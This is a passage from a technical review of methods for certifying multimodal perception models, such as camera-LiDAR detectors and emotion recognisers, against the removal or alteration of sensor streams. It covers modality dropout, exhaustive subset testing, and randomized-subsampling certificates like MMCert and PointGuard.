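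The training schedule may explain part of the difference. Grace-BEV normally starts from a pretrained camera-only model, then trains the router and gate, and finally adjusts the whole network. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the same architecture reached only 41.6 mAP with both sensors and 4.8 without LiDAR. A similar training problem could partly explain the poor result for plain dropout on BEVFusion-MIT.

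*AffectVerse* (2026), on emotion recognition, measures the trade-off more cleanly because it varies only the dropout rate. Without dropout, removing a modality lowered the score by 5.12 percentage points. A dropout rate of 15% reduced this drop by 63% but lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 30% reduced the drop to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95 points.

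Training on damaged data can also make a model better at handling faults in one sensor but worse at handling faults in the other. In the 2022 benchmark, fine-tuning a detector called MVX-Net on simulated faults raised its average score under camera faults from 44.3 to 49.1 mAP but lowered its average under LiDAR faults from 26.4 to 24.6. Its score on clean data fell from 61.0 to 59.4.

### How often to withhold each sensor

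Zhang and colleagues also tested how to divide the dropout between the sensors. They used the full Grace-BEV model, not plain BEVFusion-MIT, and always kept both sensors in half of the training examples:

| LiDAR withheld in training | Cameras withheld in training | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
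| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

Grace-BEV performs very poorly without LiDAR if it always had LiDAR in training, even though it has an image pathway that doesn't need it. Withholding LiDAR from 10% of training examples raises the model's score without LiDAR from 5.2 to 22.1. Withholding it from more than 25% brings no further gain and makes the model worse at handling the loss of its cameras.

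Clean performance varies by less than one point across the table. We can infer little from this about how much dropout lowers clean performance in general, because the total share of damaged examples never changes.

### Separate pathways and learned routing

Grace-BEV and MoME, the detector of Park and colleagues, both keep a pathway that can work without the failed sensor. In Grace-BEV, the router examines the average and maximum values of the LiDAR features and computes a number α between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two sets of image features:

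F = α F_guided + (1 − α) F_independent.

F_guided comes from the pathway that uses LiDAR geometry, and F_independent from the one that does not. With these additions, BEVFusion-MIT reaches 32.8 mAP without LiDAR, just above the camera-only detector's 32.6, so on average it meets the standard from the 2022 benchmark. Two other detectors with the same additions reach 34.2 and 34.7 mAP without LiDAR. The additions increase the running time only from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds.

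How the router achieves this is less clear. Its average α falls from 0.81 on normal inputs to about 0.49 when the LiDAR is missing. The router should receive the same empty point cloud in every scene, so α should be close to 0.49 each time. Yet when Zhang and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, the detector scored only 24.1, which is hard to reconcile with the router's results.

Like CMT, MoME starts with a set of object queries, which are slots that the network tries to fill with detected objects. It has three decoders, one for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. For each query, a router selects one decoder based on the sensor features near the query's location.

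Park and colleagues first train the decoders on complete data. They then freeze the decoders and train the router with the camera missing in a third of cases and the LiDAR missing in another third. The decoder that uses both sensors is therefore never trained on damaged inputs, which helps preserve its performance on clean ones.

The router mostly sends queries to the intended decoder. On undamaged inputs, 94% of queries go to the decoder that uses both sensors. Without LiDAR, 92% go to the camera decoder, and without cameras, all go to the LiDAR decoder. When the LiDAR covers only 120°, 62% go to the camera decoder, close to the two thirds of the circle that the LiDAR no longer covers.

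Running all three decoders and keeping the most confident answers reduced clean mAP to 33.4, because confidence values from separately trained decoders are not comparable.

In Park and colleagues' own tests, MoME beat CMT by 42.5 to 38.3 mAP without LiDAR and by 63.6 to 61.7 without cameras. Zhang and colleagues retrained both models and found smaller differences of 2.8 and 0.4 points. Park and colleagues measured the largest advantage when LiDAR was only partly removed, leaving a 120° view, with 50.6 mAP for MoME and 43.9 for CMT. Without LiDAR, MoME and CMT also score higher than Grace-BEV, but they have about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT, so routing alone does not explain their lead.

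*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a fusion module to BEVFusion to handle missing or corrupted sensors. The detector in *SARFusion* (2026) has separate camera, LiDAR and combined branches, with a router trained to choose among them according to the scene.

### Average scores and individual scenes

None of these results guarantees that a model will still detect a particular object after losing a sensor. mAP pools the detections from the whole test set, so two models can have the same score and miss different objects. Grace-BEV without LiDAR matches the camera-only detector on average, but it may miss a pedestrian that the camera-only detector finds.

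Tests with random failures are even further from a guarantee. *ModalPatch* (2026) tests an add-on for existing detectors by dropping the camera and LiDAR independently, each with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, both sensors work in 81% of cases, so the score mainly reflects performance with no sensor missing.

The more sensors a model has, the more combinations of them can go missing. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) includes a 19-sensor system whose performance stayed mostly unchanged until five sensors were missing. But there are 3,876 ways to remove four of the 19, and average performance could stay stable even if a few of those combinations caused most predictions to fail.

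The scores also hold only for the null inputs used in the tests. Only a check of the particular scene can establish whether the model in a car approaching a pedestrian still detects that pedestrian with the null input the car's own software supplies.

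## Certifying whole-stream removal by testing every combination

If a cut sensor always leaves the same known null input, an attacker who removes whole streams has only a few options, and a certifier can test them all. For the car with one camera and one LiDAR, where the attacker can cut one sensor at a time, the set W contains only three inputs: the intact one, the one without the camera, and the one without the LiDAR. If the model predicts "pedestrian" on all three, those runs prove that no attack in W can change its prediction for this scene.

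For a system with T sensors, of which the attacker can remove at most r, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the complete input and record the predicted class.
2. List every set of one to r sensors.
3. For each set, replace the data from its sensors with their null inputs and run the model again.
4. If any prediction differs from the first, that set of sensors is a successful attack. If none differs, the input has a certificate of radius r.

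Testing every combination is an exact method in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, since it determines whether a successful attack exists. It uses no random sampling, so it needs no error level. It also leaves the model unchanged, so clean accuracy stays the same. It assumes that the model is deterministic. If rounding errors vary between runs, a near tie between two classes could come out differently on another run.

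The test can't make a fragile model robust. The standard BEVFusion-MIT detector scored 0.0 mAP without LiDAR, so the test would certify almost none of its detections against losing that sensor.

### The number of runs

There are C(T, j) ways to choose j sensors out of T, so the number of forward passes (runs of the model) is

N(T, r) = C(T, 0) + C(T, 1) + … + C(T, r).

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe a car with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, which makes 12 sensors. For r = 2, the certifier needs one run on the complete input, 12 runs with one sensor missing and 66 with two missing, or 79 in total. The table compares this car with a version without radar and with a system of 20 sensors:

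| Sensors removed, at most | 7 sensors | 12 sensors | 20 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 29 | 79 | 211 |
| 3 | 64 | 299 | 1,351 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,586 | 21,700 |

Zhang and colleagues measured about 41 milliseconds per run for BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV. At that speed, 79 runs take 3.2 seconds and 21,700 take about 15 minutes. That is too slow to check every frame of a drive unless the runs happen in parallel, but it is acceptable for testing recorded scenes. A smoothed model needs around 100 runs just to make a prediction.

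Mid-level fusion can reduce the computation. If every sensor has its own encoder, each encoder has only two inputs to process, the real data and the null input. For the nuScenes car, 24 encoder runs therefore cover all 79 cases, and only the layers after the merge have to run 79 times.

Testing only the 66 pairs is not enough, because a neural network's prediction can survive the loss of two sensors but change when only one of them is lost. For example, a model may recognise a pedestrian when the front camera and the LiDAR are both missing, yet miss the same pedestrian when only the camera is missing and the LiDAR data is ambiguous.

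The certifier can also test particular combinations of more than r streams. If all six cameras share a power supply, an attacker could realistically disable them together, and testing that case takes one more run. Raising r to 6 to include it would take 2,510 runs.

### Decremental stability

Research on explaining predictions contains a closely related definition. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, study methods that mark some features of an input x as the explanation for a prediction. They write the explanation as φ(x), a list with a 1 for each marked feature and a 0 for each of the others. A mask α has the same form and states which features the model f receives, so x ⊙ α is the input with all other features set to zero. The prediction is decrementally stable with radius r if

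f(x ⊙ α) and f(x ⊙ φ(x)) give the same class for every α that contains φ(x) and omits at most r features.

In other words, removing up to r features from outside the explanation must not change the predicted class.

If each feature is a whole sensor and the null input is zero, this is the certificate described above, except that the features in the explanation are never removed. That restriction suits a car with some sensors that the attacker cannot reach. If only the radars and the LiDAR are exposed, the cameras can serve as φ(x), and 22 masks cover the loss of any two exposed sensors. Decremental stability also requires that the cameras alone give the same class.

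Xue and colleagues also define full stability, which has no limit on the number of omitted features. They point out that an exhaustive check would involve 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ masks, where n is the number of features and k is the number in the explanation. In one experiment, they divided each image into 64 patches and marked a quarter of them as the explanation, which leaves 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, masks. They therefore use multiplicative smoothing, which derives a guarantee from random masking.

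With few sensors, the exponential growth matters much less. The nuScenes car has only 4,095 combinations with at least one working sensor.

For larger systems, one option is to test a random sample of combinations. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this with feature masks in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, because they consider exhaustive enumeration intractable. Their method concerns added features, but the same statistics apply to removed ones. If N random combinations all preserve the prediction, and N is at least log(δ) / log(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ at most a share ε of all combinations would change it. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.001, 688 runs are enough.

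In the 20-sensor system, however, 1% of the combinations is 217, and an attacker needs only one. Ruling out a single harmful combination with the same confidence would take about 150,000 random runs, seven times the number needed to test every combination once.

Control theory has a similar problem. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) study linear systems, in which simple equations link the sensor readings to the system's state, in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*. Such a system is r-sparse observable if removing any r sensors leaves enough readings to determine the state. This property covers every possible state at once, whereas a certificate for one scene does not. Mao and colleagues prove that checking it is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all systems unless P = NP. They also identify a large class of systems for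 which a fast check exists, but fused neural networks have no comparable fast check so far.

### From a class label to a detected pedestrian

When a detector loses a sensor, the coordinates of its boxes shift slightly. Requiring identical output would rule out almost every certificate, so the certifier has to decide which changes are acceptable.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a starting point. It certifies camera-LiDAR detectors against rotation and shifting of the vehicle ahead, using two criteria. The detector must always return a box for the vehicle with a confidence above a threshold, usually 0.8, and it must always return a box that overlaps enough with the true one. The paper measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together.

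A certificate for removal can require a single box to meet both criteria. For every set of at most r missing sensors, the detector must return a box b that has the class "pedestrian", a confidence of at least η, and an IoU of at least v with the true box.

Once the thresholds are fixed, the certifier can easily check this criterion by running the detector on each combination and inspecting the boxes. Other forms of verification have to bound the overlap across infinitely many inputs. *VerifIoU* (2024) explains that this is difficult because IoU depends on several coordinates at once and is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification of detectors does not yet extend to large models and datasets. The object detection benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a heavily reduced network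 and images of 52 × 52 pixels. Enumeration works with a detector of any size because it only has to run the detector.

Choosing the thresholds is harder. Suppose that, seen from above, a pedestrian occupies a square of 0.6 m × 0.6 m and a car a rectangle of 4.5 m × 1.8 m. Without LiDAR, the detector places both boxes 0.3 m too far to one side. The pedestrian's IoU falls to 0.33 and the car's to 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the pedestrian and accept the car, although the position error is the same. Matching boxes by distance, as the nuScenes score does, avoids this problem. With a limit of 0.5 m, both detections would pass.

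A weaker criterion may certify more objects, but each certificate guarantees less. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), certifies image detectors against printed patches that hide objects. Its criterion is intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers. They acknowledge that a box around the entire image would satisfy this criterion perfectly without locating the object. Their main measure, certified recall, is the share of real objects with a certificate, so it does not limit false detections. Such a limit also matters for a car. If losing a camera makes the detector report a pedestrian on an empty motorway, the car brakes unnecessarily, even though every real object may still pass the test.

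The certifier also needs a reference box to compare outputs against. Recorded test scenes have human annotations, but a car on the road can only compare its outputs with sensors removed to its own output from all sensors. A certificate issued on the road therefore proves only that the output is stable when sensors are removed.

### Published tests of sensor subsets

Little published work tests sensor subsets to certify robustness, and no method appears to certify individual inputs against every subset. The idea of a worst-case test dates back to at least 2006, when, according to *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), Globerson and Roweis studied an attacker that sets a limited number of features to zero, choosing the most harmful ones for each input. To counter this, they trained classifiers that don't depend on small sets of features.

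Several evaluations already include most of the necessary runs. *EmbraceNet* (2019) tested all 255 combinations of eight gas sensors. For a system with 19 sensors, it tested at most 1,000 random combinations of each size, for a total of 14,319 out of 524,287 possible combinations. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) set missing data to zero and averaged scores over all combinations. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) tested all seven combinations of language, sound and video, applying each one to every test sample.

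Researchers could turn such an evaluation into a certificate just by combining the results differently. They would count an input as certified if the model classifies it correctly under every combination, rather than averaging over inputs first. The resulting figure can be much lower than the average. If a model is correct on 99% of scenes under each of the nuScenes car's 79 combinations, its certified accuracy at radius 2 could be anywhere from 21% to 99%, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same scenes.

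*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) gives a different type of formal guarantee for every non-empty subset of modalities. The model returns a set of possible classes, and for each subset of modalities, this set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is an average over inputs, so an attacker who picks the worst subset for each scene could raise the error rate above 10%. With a camera and a LiDAR, which have three non-empty subsets, it could reach 30%.

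*CLARGA* (2025) instead bounds how much a fused model's output can change when a fixed embedding replaces one modality. The proof assumes the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly the modalities influence one another, stay constant, although a missing modality would normally change them. For a single known null input, running the model once more gives the exact change, without a bound.

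Verification research has made more progress on attacks that change a few pixels. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and running the network once per set would not be enough, because the attacker can give each changed pixel any value. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work by proving safety for larger sets of pixels, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them.

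*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the winning class's lead for a whole group of pixel sets. If the bound is positive, every set in the group is safe. If not, the method splits the group and tries again, passing the smallest undecided cases to an exact solver. On small image classifiers with five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, taking an average of 75 and 151 seconds respectively. Grouping could in principle also eliminate many of the 21,700 runs for a 20-sensor system, but nobody appears to have tried it on whole sensors.

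### Where the proof stops

The proof covers only the null inputs that the certifier tested, and the choice of null input can matter a lot. In *Malformer* (2026), a malware detector that converts each program into text, graph, image and audio data, an image of all zeros or all ones strongly skewed the prediction. Setting the image encoder's output to zero, as dropout had done in training, reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), the standard substitute for a failed sensor is its average value in the training data.

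A certifier who is unsure which null input will occur can test several. With m possible null inputs per sensor, the number of runs becomes the sum of C(T, j) · mʲ for j from 0 to r. If each sensor on the nuScenes car has three possible null inputs, certifying radius 2 takes 631 runs instead of 79.

There is no similarly short list of cases to test when a stream is replaced rather than removed, because a false camera image can contain anything. In the linear systems that Mao and colleagues study, the state can be recovered despite s falsified sensors only if it can also be recovered after removing any 2s sensors, so tolerating one falsified sensor requires tolerating the loss of any two.

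The check also has to start from complete data. Once an attacker has cut the LiDAR, the car can test what would happen if it also lost a camera, but it can't reconstruct the prediction it would have made with the LiDAR.

Timing adds further combinations when a model uses several frames. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* treats a failed sensor as missing for the whole period that the model sees, but an attacker can cut it partway through. A permanent cut can begin at any of the k frames, so each missing sensor has k possible patterns of missing frames. For the nuScenes car with r = 2 and four frames, this requires 1,105 runs. If the attacker can also switch the interference on and off, each missing sensor has 15 possible patterns, and the total rises to 15,031 runs. A tracker that carries information forward indefinitely has no fixed number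 of frames, so the count keeps growing during the drive.

A model that uses only the current frame is easier to certify. Suppose the rest of the car receives only the predicted class, and every frame of a drive without an attack has a certificate. The attacker can't alter any prediction, so the car drives as it would have without the attack and encounters the same certified frames. This argument fails for detection, where an attack may still shift a bounding box within the certified tolerance. The car may then brake slightly earlier or later and reach uncertified scenes.

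Partial removal produces far too many possible inputs to test them all, and testing only the full and empty clouds does not show how the model handles the cases in between. The model may rely on its cameras when the cloud is empty, but a cloud missing only the pedestrian's points can look like a normal scan of an empty road.

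## Certifying partial removal by random subsampling

Certifying a model against partial removal requires a proof that covers every possible deletion. MMCert, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024 as the first certified defence for multimodal models, provides such a proof. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes end-to-end certification of multimodal fusion as a challenge.

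### The procedure

MMCert treats each modality as a collection of basic elements, such as pixels, LiDAR points or video frames. The attacker knows the model completely, can attack all modalities at once and has a separate budget of r_i elements for each modality i. To classify an input and certify the result, the procedure goes through five steps:

1. From the n_i elements of each modality, draw k_i at random without repetition and discard the others.
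2. Let the base model classify this reduced copy.
3. Repeat both steps N times and predict the class with the most votes.
4. Compute a lower bound p_A on the winner's true vote share and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's, using the Clopper-Pearson method.
5. Check whether the vote gap, p_A − p_B, is large enough for the budget in question.

Randomized ablation instead draws all its elements from one pool.

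### The theorem

Let D be the number of different copies that the procedure can draw before the attack, D′ the number it can draw afterwards, and S the number of copies that are possible both before and after. If the attack leaves n′_i elements in modality i, of which e_i are original, then

D = ∏ C(n_i, k_i), D′ = ∏ C(n′_i, k_i), S = ∏ C(e_i, k_i),

where each product runs over all modalities. Leaving out two tiny rounding terms, the theorem guarantees that the prediction survives if

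(D/D′)(p_A − 1 + S/D) ≥ (D/D′) p_B + 1 − S/D′.

The left side is the smallest share of the vote that the winner could have after the attack, and the right side is the largest share that the runner-up could have. Multiplying both sides by D′/D and rearranging gives a condition on the vote gap:

p_A − p_B ≥ 1 + D′/D − 2S/D.

This becomes much simpler for each of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues consider, and the results can be expressed with two ratios. The first is the overlap, which is now a product over all modalities, ρ = ∏ C(n_i − r_i, k_i) / C(n_i, k_i). The second, σ = ∏ C(n_i, k_i) / C(n_i + r_i, k_i), is the probability that a copy drawn after an addition attack contains none of the added elements.

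| Attack | What changes | Vote gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | all remaining elements are original, so D′ = S | 1 − ρ |
| Addition | all original elements remain, so S = D | 1/σ − 1 |
| Modification | the number of elements stays the same, so D′ = D | 2(1 − ρ) |

To see where the differences come from, suppose a clip has five frames and each copy keeps two, which makes ten possible copies. The base model classifies eight of them as "happy" and two as "sad", so the vote gap is 0.6.

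If the attacker deletes one frame, the four copies that contain it disappear. In the worst case, all four were votes for "happy", which still wins by four to two. If the attacker adds a frame, the ten original copies remain and five new ones become possible. Even if the model classifies all five as "sad", "happy" wins by eight to seven. If the attacker modifies a frame, four new copies replace four of the originals, and "happy" can lose by four to six. The formulas give the same results, since they require a gap of 0.4 for deletion, 0.5 for addition and 0.8 for modification.

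Deletion is the easiest attack to certify against because it creates no new subsamples. Every subsample that can be drawn from the remaining data could also be drawn before the attack, so the original vote already includes it. False data creates subsamples that were not in the original vote, and the certificate must hold even if the base model assigns all of them to the runner-up class.

The lower requirement applies only if the deleted elements drop out of the list from which the procedure draws. If an attacker blacks out a video frame and the software does not detect this, the black frame can still be drawn into a copy. The certifier must then count the frame as modified, which doubles the required gap. Marking missing elements with an unmistakable null symbol avoids this problem, because the procedure can recognise and skip them.

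### Results on emotion recognition

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of video recordings of 24 actors speaking with different emotions. They trained a model on 16 of the actors and tested it on four others. The model classifies the speaker's emotion as one of seven from the face and voice. It uses mid-level fusion, with an attention mechanism that gives most weight to features on which both modalities agree.

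Each clip lasts 3.6 seconds and contains 108 image frames and 79,380 single samples of the sound wave (22,050 per second), which the paper calls audio frames. Every copy kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio samples, or 4.6% of the images and 1.3% of the audio. The researchers trained the model on similarly reduced clips, keeping between 0% and 5% of each modality. They used 100 votes and an error level of 0.001.

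The MMCert paper compares its method with an adapted version of randomized ablation that merges both modalities into one list and keeps 3,000 elements, a number chosen to give the two methods similar accuracy without an attack. When the attacker could modify 8 image frames and 8 audio samples, MMCert certified correct predictions for more than 40% of the test clips and randomized ablation for none.

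The MMCert paper gives two reasons for the difference. MMCert can keep a different fraction of each modality, whereas the pooled method keeps the same fraction of both on average. The pooled method also gives the base model a varying number of image frames, which makes the model's task less predictable.

The small number of votes also matters. For this attack, randomized ablation, the pooled method, has an overlap of about 0.54 and therefore needs a vote gap of 0.92, while MMCert has an overlap of 0.61 and needs 0.78. With seven classes, even 100 unanimous votes prove a gap of only 0.83, so randomized ablation could not have certified any clip, however good its base model was. It could have done so with around 200 unanimous votes, so the 0% does not mean that the method is useless at this budget.

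A comparison of the three attack types gives a similar picture. The attacker could now affect 10 image frames and 10 audio samples. The certified accuracies in this table come from the paper, while the other two columns follow from the formulas:

| Attack | Vote gap required | Votes needed out of 100 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.46 | 89 | above 60% |
| Addition | 0.78 | 99 | above 40% |
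| Modification | 0.93 | impossible | 0% |

The zero for modification results from the sampling budget. Wang and colleagues' printed formula for the runner-up assigns an upper bound of zero to a class that receives no votes, which would raise the largest provable gap from 0.83 under the standard formula to 0.915. That is still too low. About 240 unanimous votes would certify a clip against this attack. Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises with the number of votes, but the computation required grows in proportion.

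According to the formulas, modifying 8 elements per modality and adding 10 both require a gap of about 0.78. This explains why MMCert certified similar shares of the clips in the two cases, slightly more than 40% in each.

### Road segmentation and the choice of k

The second experiment used KITTI Road, a set of street scenes that each have a colour image and a depth image of 375 × 1,242 pixels. The model labels every pixel as free road or not, so each scene requires 465,750 certificates. The researchers trained the model on 231 scenes and tested it on 58.

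Wang and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni method because dividing the error level equally among so many pixels would make each certificate very hard to obtain. The method starts with the pixels that have the clearest votes, relaxes the requirement slightly with each one it accepts, and abstains on the rest. The probability that any certificate in the scene is wrong stays below 0.001. The requirement is still demanding. By the standard bounds, 100 unanimous votes for a pixel can prove a gap of no more than about 0.63, compared with 0.83 for a whole clip in the emotion test.

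Each copy kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, and MMCert again outperformed randomized ablation at every budget tested. The researchers then varied the ratio while keeping the total at 10,000. The ratio made little difference when the attacker could modify equally many pixels in both images, but keeping fewer depth pixels worked better when the attacker could modify more of them.

An approximation of the overlap shows why. When both images have n pixels and each copy keeps only a small fraction of them,

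ρ ≈ exp(−(r₁k₁ + r₂k₂)/n).

With equal budgets, only the sum k₁ + k₂ matters. When the depth budget is larger, each depth pixel kept reduces the overlap more than each colour pixel kept. For example, if the attacker can modify 5 colour pixels and 20 depth pixels, keeping 5,000 pixels of each image requires a vote gap of 0.47. Keeping 7,500 colour and 2,500 depth pixels lowers this to 0.34, and keeping 9,000 colour and 1,000 depth pixels lowers it to 0.26.

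Wang and colleagues therefore recommend sampling less from the modality that is easier to attack, as long as accuracy on undamaged inputs does not drop. In the extreme case, the attacker cannot reach one of the sensors, such as a car's camera, but can reach another, such as its LiDAR. The car could then pass the complete image to the base model in every copy and sample only the point cloud. The camera's factor in ρ would be exactly 1, so using the full image would not weaken the certificate.

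### What counts as an element

A radius of 10 covers very different lengths of time in video and audio. At 30 frames per second, 10 image frames last a third of a second, while 10 audio samples last less than half a millisecond. An attacker who can interrupt a microphone would probably remove far more than 10 samples.

With the video intact, 100 unanimous votes certify robustness to the deletion of about 140 audio samples, or 6 milliseconds of sound. Even 100,000 unanimous votes extend this only to about 31 milliseconds.

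Larger elements would let the certificate cover a longer loss of audio. If the certifier divided the audio into 108 blocks of 735 samples and kept five blocks per copy, the arithmetic would be the same as for the image frames. With 100 unanimous votes, the certificate would then cover the loss of 31 blocks, or about one second. However, a block counts as damaged if the attacker touches even one of its samples, so an attacker who deleted 108 separate samples, one per block, would damage every block and exceed any budget. Blocks therefore suit attacks that interrupt a stream for a continuous period. The base model would also have to recognise an emotion from five short fragments of speech, which the published experiments do not test.

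### LiDAR points

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) applied the same idea to point clouds before MMCert. It classifies random subsets of k points and derives the same three conditions for a single modality. It also proves that the result is tight, meaning that no method can derive a larger radius from the same vote shares without further assumptions about the base model.

PointGuard's main tests used ModelNet40, which contains point clouds of individual objects from 40 categories, each cloud with 2,048 points. With 16 points per copy and 10,000 votes, PointGuard certified 69.7% of the objects against changes to 30 points. An unprotected classifier scored 0% under an actual attack of that size.

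Deletion was again easier to certify. Certified accuracy was 73.4% for 50 deleted points, 64.3% for 100 and 53.5% for 150. An empirical defence called DUP-Net, which filters out outlying points, scored only about three to four percentage points higher against one deletion attack, and a stronger attack could lower its scores.

An object can be recognisable from 16 of its points, but a street scene is harder. For the LiDAR discussed earlier, with up to 28,800 points per turn, clearing a 10° sector removes 800 points. With PointGuard's voting settings, even a unanimous vote could certify robustness to this loss only if each subsampled copy contained no more than about 210 points. If a pedestrian accounts for 100 points of the full scan, such a copy contains fewer than one of them on average. The base model could therefore hardly ever detect the pedestrian, although the certificate is supposed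 to protect that detection.

Running the certificate on a small region around each object would avoid this, but a jammed sector can remove every point in that region.

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaces random sampling with a fixed division of the point cloud. A hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a seemingly random number, assigns each point to one of 400 groups. The base model classifies each non-empty group, and the majority vote is the prediction. Because the division is fixed, the certificate has no error level and is always correct.

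Deleting a point affects only its own group. In the worst case, that group switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certified number of deletions is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with a deterministic rule for ties. With 400 groups, it cannot exceed 200. Adding a point also affects only one group, while modifying a point can affect two and reduce the lead by up to four. Deletion loses the advantage it has over addition under random sampling, because a group that has lost a point is a new input that the base model has not yet classified.

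On clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% of objects against 50 arbitrary changes, compared with 0% for PointGuard. Zhang and colleagues had set PointGuard to 256 points per copy so that both methods had similar accuracy without an attack. At that setting, certifying an object against 50 modified points requires a vote gap of 1.45. The gap cannot exceed 1, so PointGuard could not have certified any object, however many votes it used. Certifying against 50 deletions requires a gap of only 0.73, so the 0% result is little evidence of PointGuard's value against removal.

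PointGuard was more accurate than PointCert under actual attacks that deleted thousands of points. PointCert's groups shrink as points are deleted, whereas each PointGuard copy still contains k points.

### Sequences whose positions shift

MMCert's count of deleted elements assumes that deletion leaves the other elements unchanged. This is true for LiDAR points, which carry their own coordinates, and for video frames with reliable time stamps. It can fail when software numbers the elements as they arrive. If an attacker deletes the first frame of a clip, every later frame's number drops by one, and they all count as altered under a budget based on position and content.

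Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, solve this problem by removing positions from the procedure. They delete each element of a sequence independently with probability p_del and close the gaps, so the base model receives only the remaining elements, in their original order. The proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of elements that appears in the same order before and after the attack, instead of comparing positions. The usual Neyman-Pearson argument is intractable here, so they derive a looser bound.

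If μ is the lower bound on the winner's vote share, the certified number of deletions is

r = ⌊log(2(1 − μ)) / log p_del⌋.

The paper's table counts edits from the attacked sequence back to the original, so the formula for an attacker who deletes is in the row marked "ins", for insertion. This formula is equivalent to MMCert's deletion condition with an overlap of p_del^r and a runner-up that receives all the votes the winner doesn't.

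The certificate again covers many more edits when the attacker can only delete elements. With p_del = 99.5% and μ = 0.999, it covers 1,239 deletions, but only 137 edits if the attacker may also insert and substitute elements.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the input is a program's sequence of bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the model classified 96.5% of one test set correctly, against 98.9% without smoothing. The median certificate covered 137 edits of any kind, or about 0.06% of the file. They did not test sensor data, but a data link that drops packets without marking the gaps would create the same problem.

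They also show how to treat groups of bytes, such as machine instructions, as single elements, much like the audio blocks above. A later version, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the deletion rate to sequence length. On text, it certified robustness to much larger sets of possible edits, with little or no loss of accuracy on undamaged inputs. It could suit recordings of varying length, since longer sequences can often tolerate a higher deletion rate.

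### Where subsampling fails

How much of a stream can the attacker delete before the proof breaks down? The emotion test gives a concrete answer. Suppose the audio is intact, each copy keeps 5 of the 108 image frames, and all votes agree. The following numbers of frames are the most that MMCert can certify:

| Attack on the image frames | 100 votes | 100,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 31 | 87 |
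| Addition | 13 | 15 |
| Modification | 10 | 13 |

Additional votes help mainly against deletion. Certifying robustness to modification always requires an overlap above one half, because the vote gap cannot exceed 1. For deletion, the overlap only has to be above zero, and with more votes we can prove a gap closer to 1.

These are best cases, since real votes are often divided. Delattre and colleagues found that MMCert-style sampling certified no examples in a test with hateful memes, where the harmful meaning arises only from the image and text together.

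The number of votes required grows rapidly once the attacker deletes more than 87 frames. Deleting 103 frames leaves exactly five, so only one of the original 111 million selections of image frames remains possible. Certifying this loss would take about two billion unanimous votes. If the attacker deletes one more frame, the procedure can no longer draw five frames. The overlap is then zero and the required gap is 1, which no finite sample can prove.

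The certificate therefore doesn't cover the removal of a whole stream, however accurate the base model is. Every vote came from a copy with five image frames, and no such copy can be drawn once the video is gone. The model may have learned to recognise emotions from the voice alone, since its training included clips with almost no image frames, but the votes provide no evidence of this. Drawing fewer frames per copy doesn't help, because even with one frame per copy the overlap is zero when all 108 frames are missing.

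A certifier could cover this case separately by withholding the video and taking a second vote on the audio alone. If the same class wins with enough certainty, the prediction also survives the loss of all 108 frames. Together with the original 100 votes, the guarantee would cover the loss of up to 31 frames or of all 108, but not the loss of a number in between, such as 60.

The failure comes from drawing a fixed number of elements from each modality. In the pooled version of randomized ablation, the number of image frames varies, and about 1.6% of the copies contain none. Those copies could still be drawn if the attacker deleted the entire video. Under PointGuard's deletion condition, about 1,130 unanimous votes would be enough to certify robustness to that deletion. On average, about 18 of those votes would come from copies without video, and on those copies the model would have to give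 the same answer from the audio alone.

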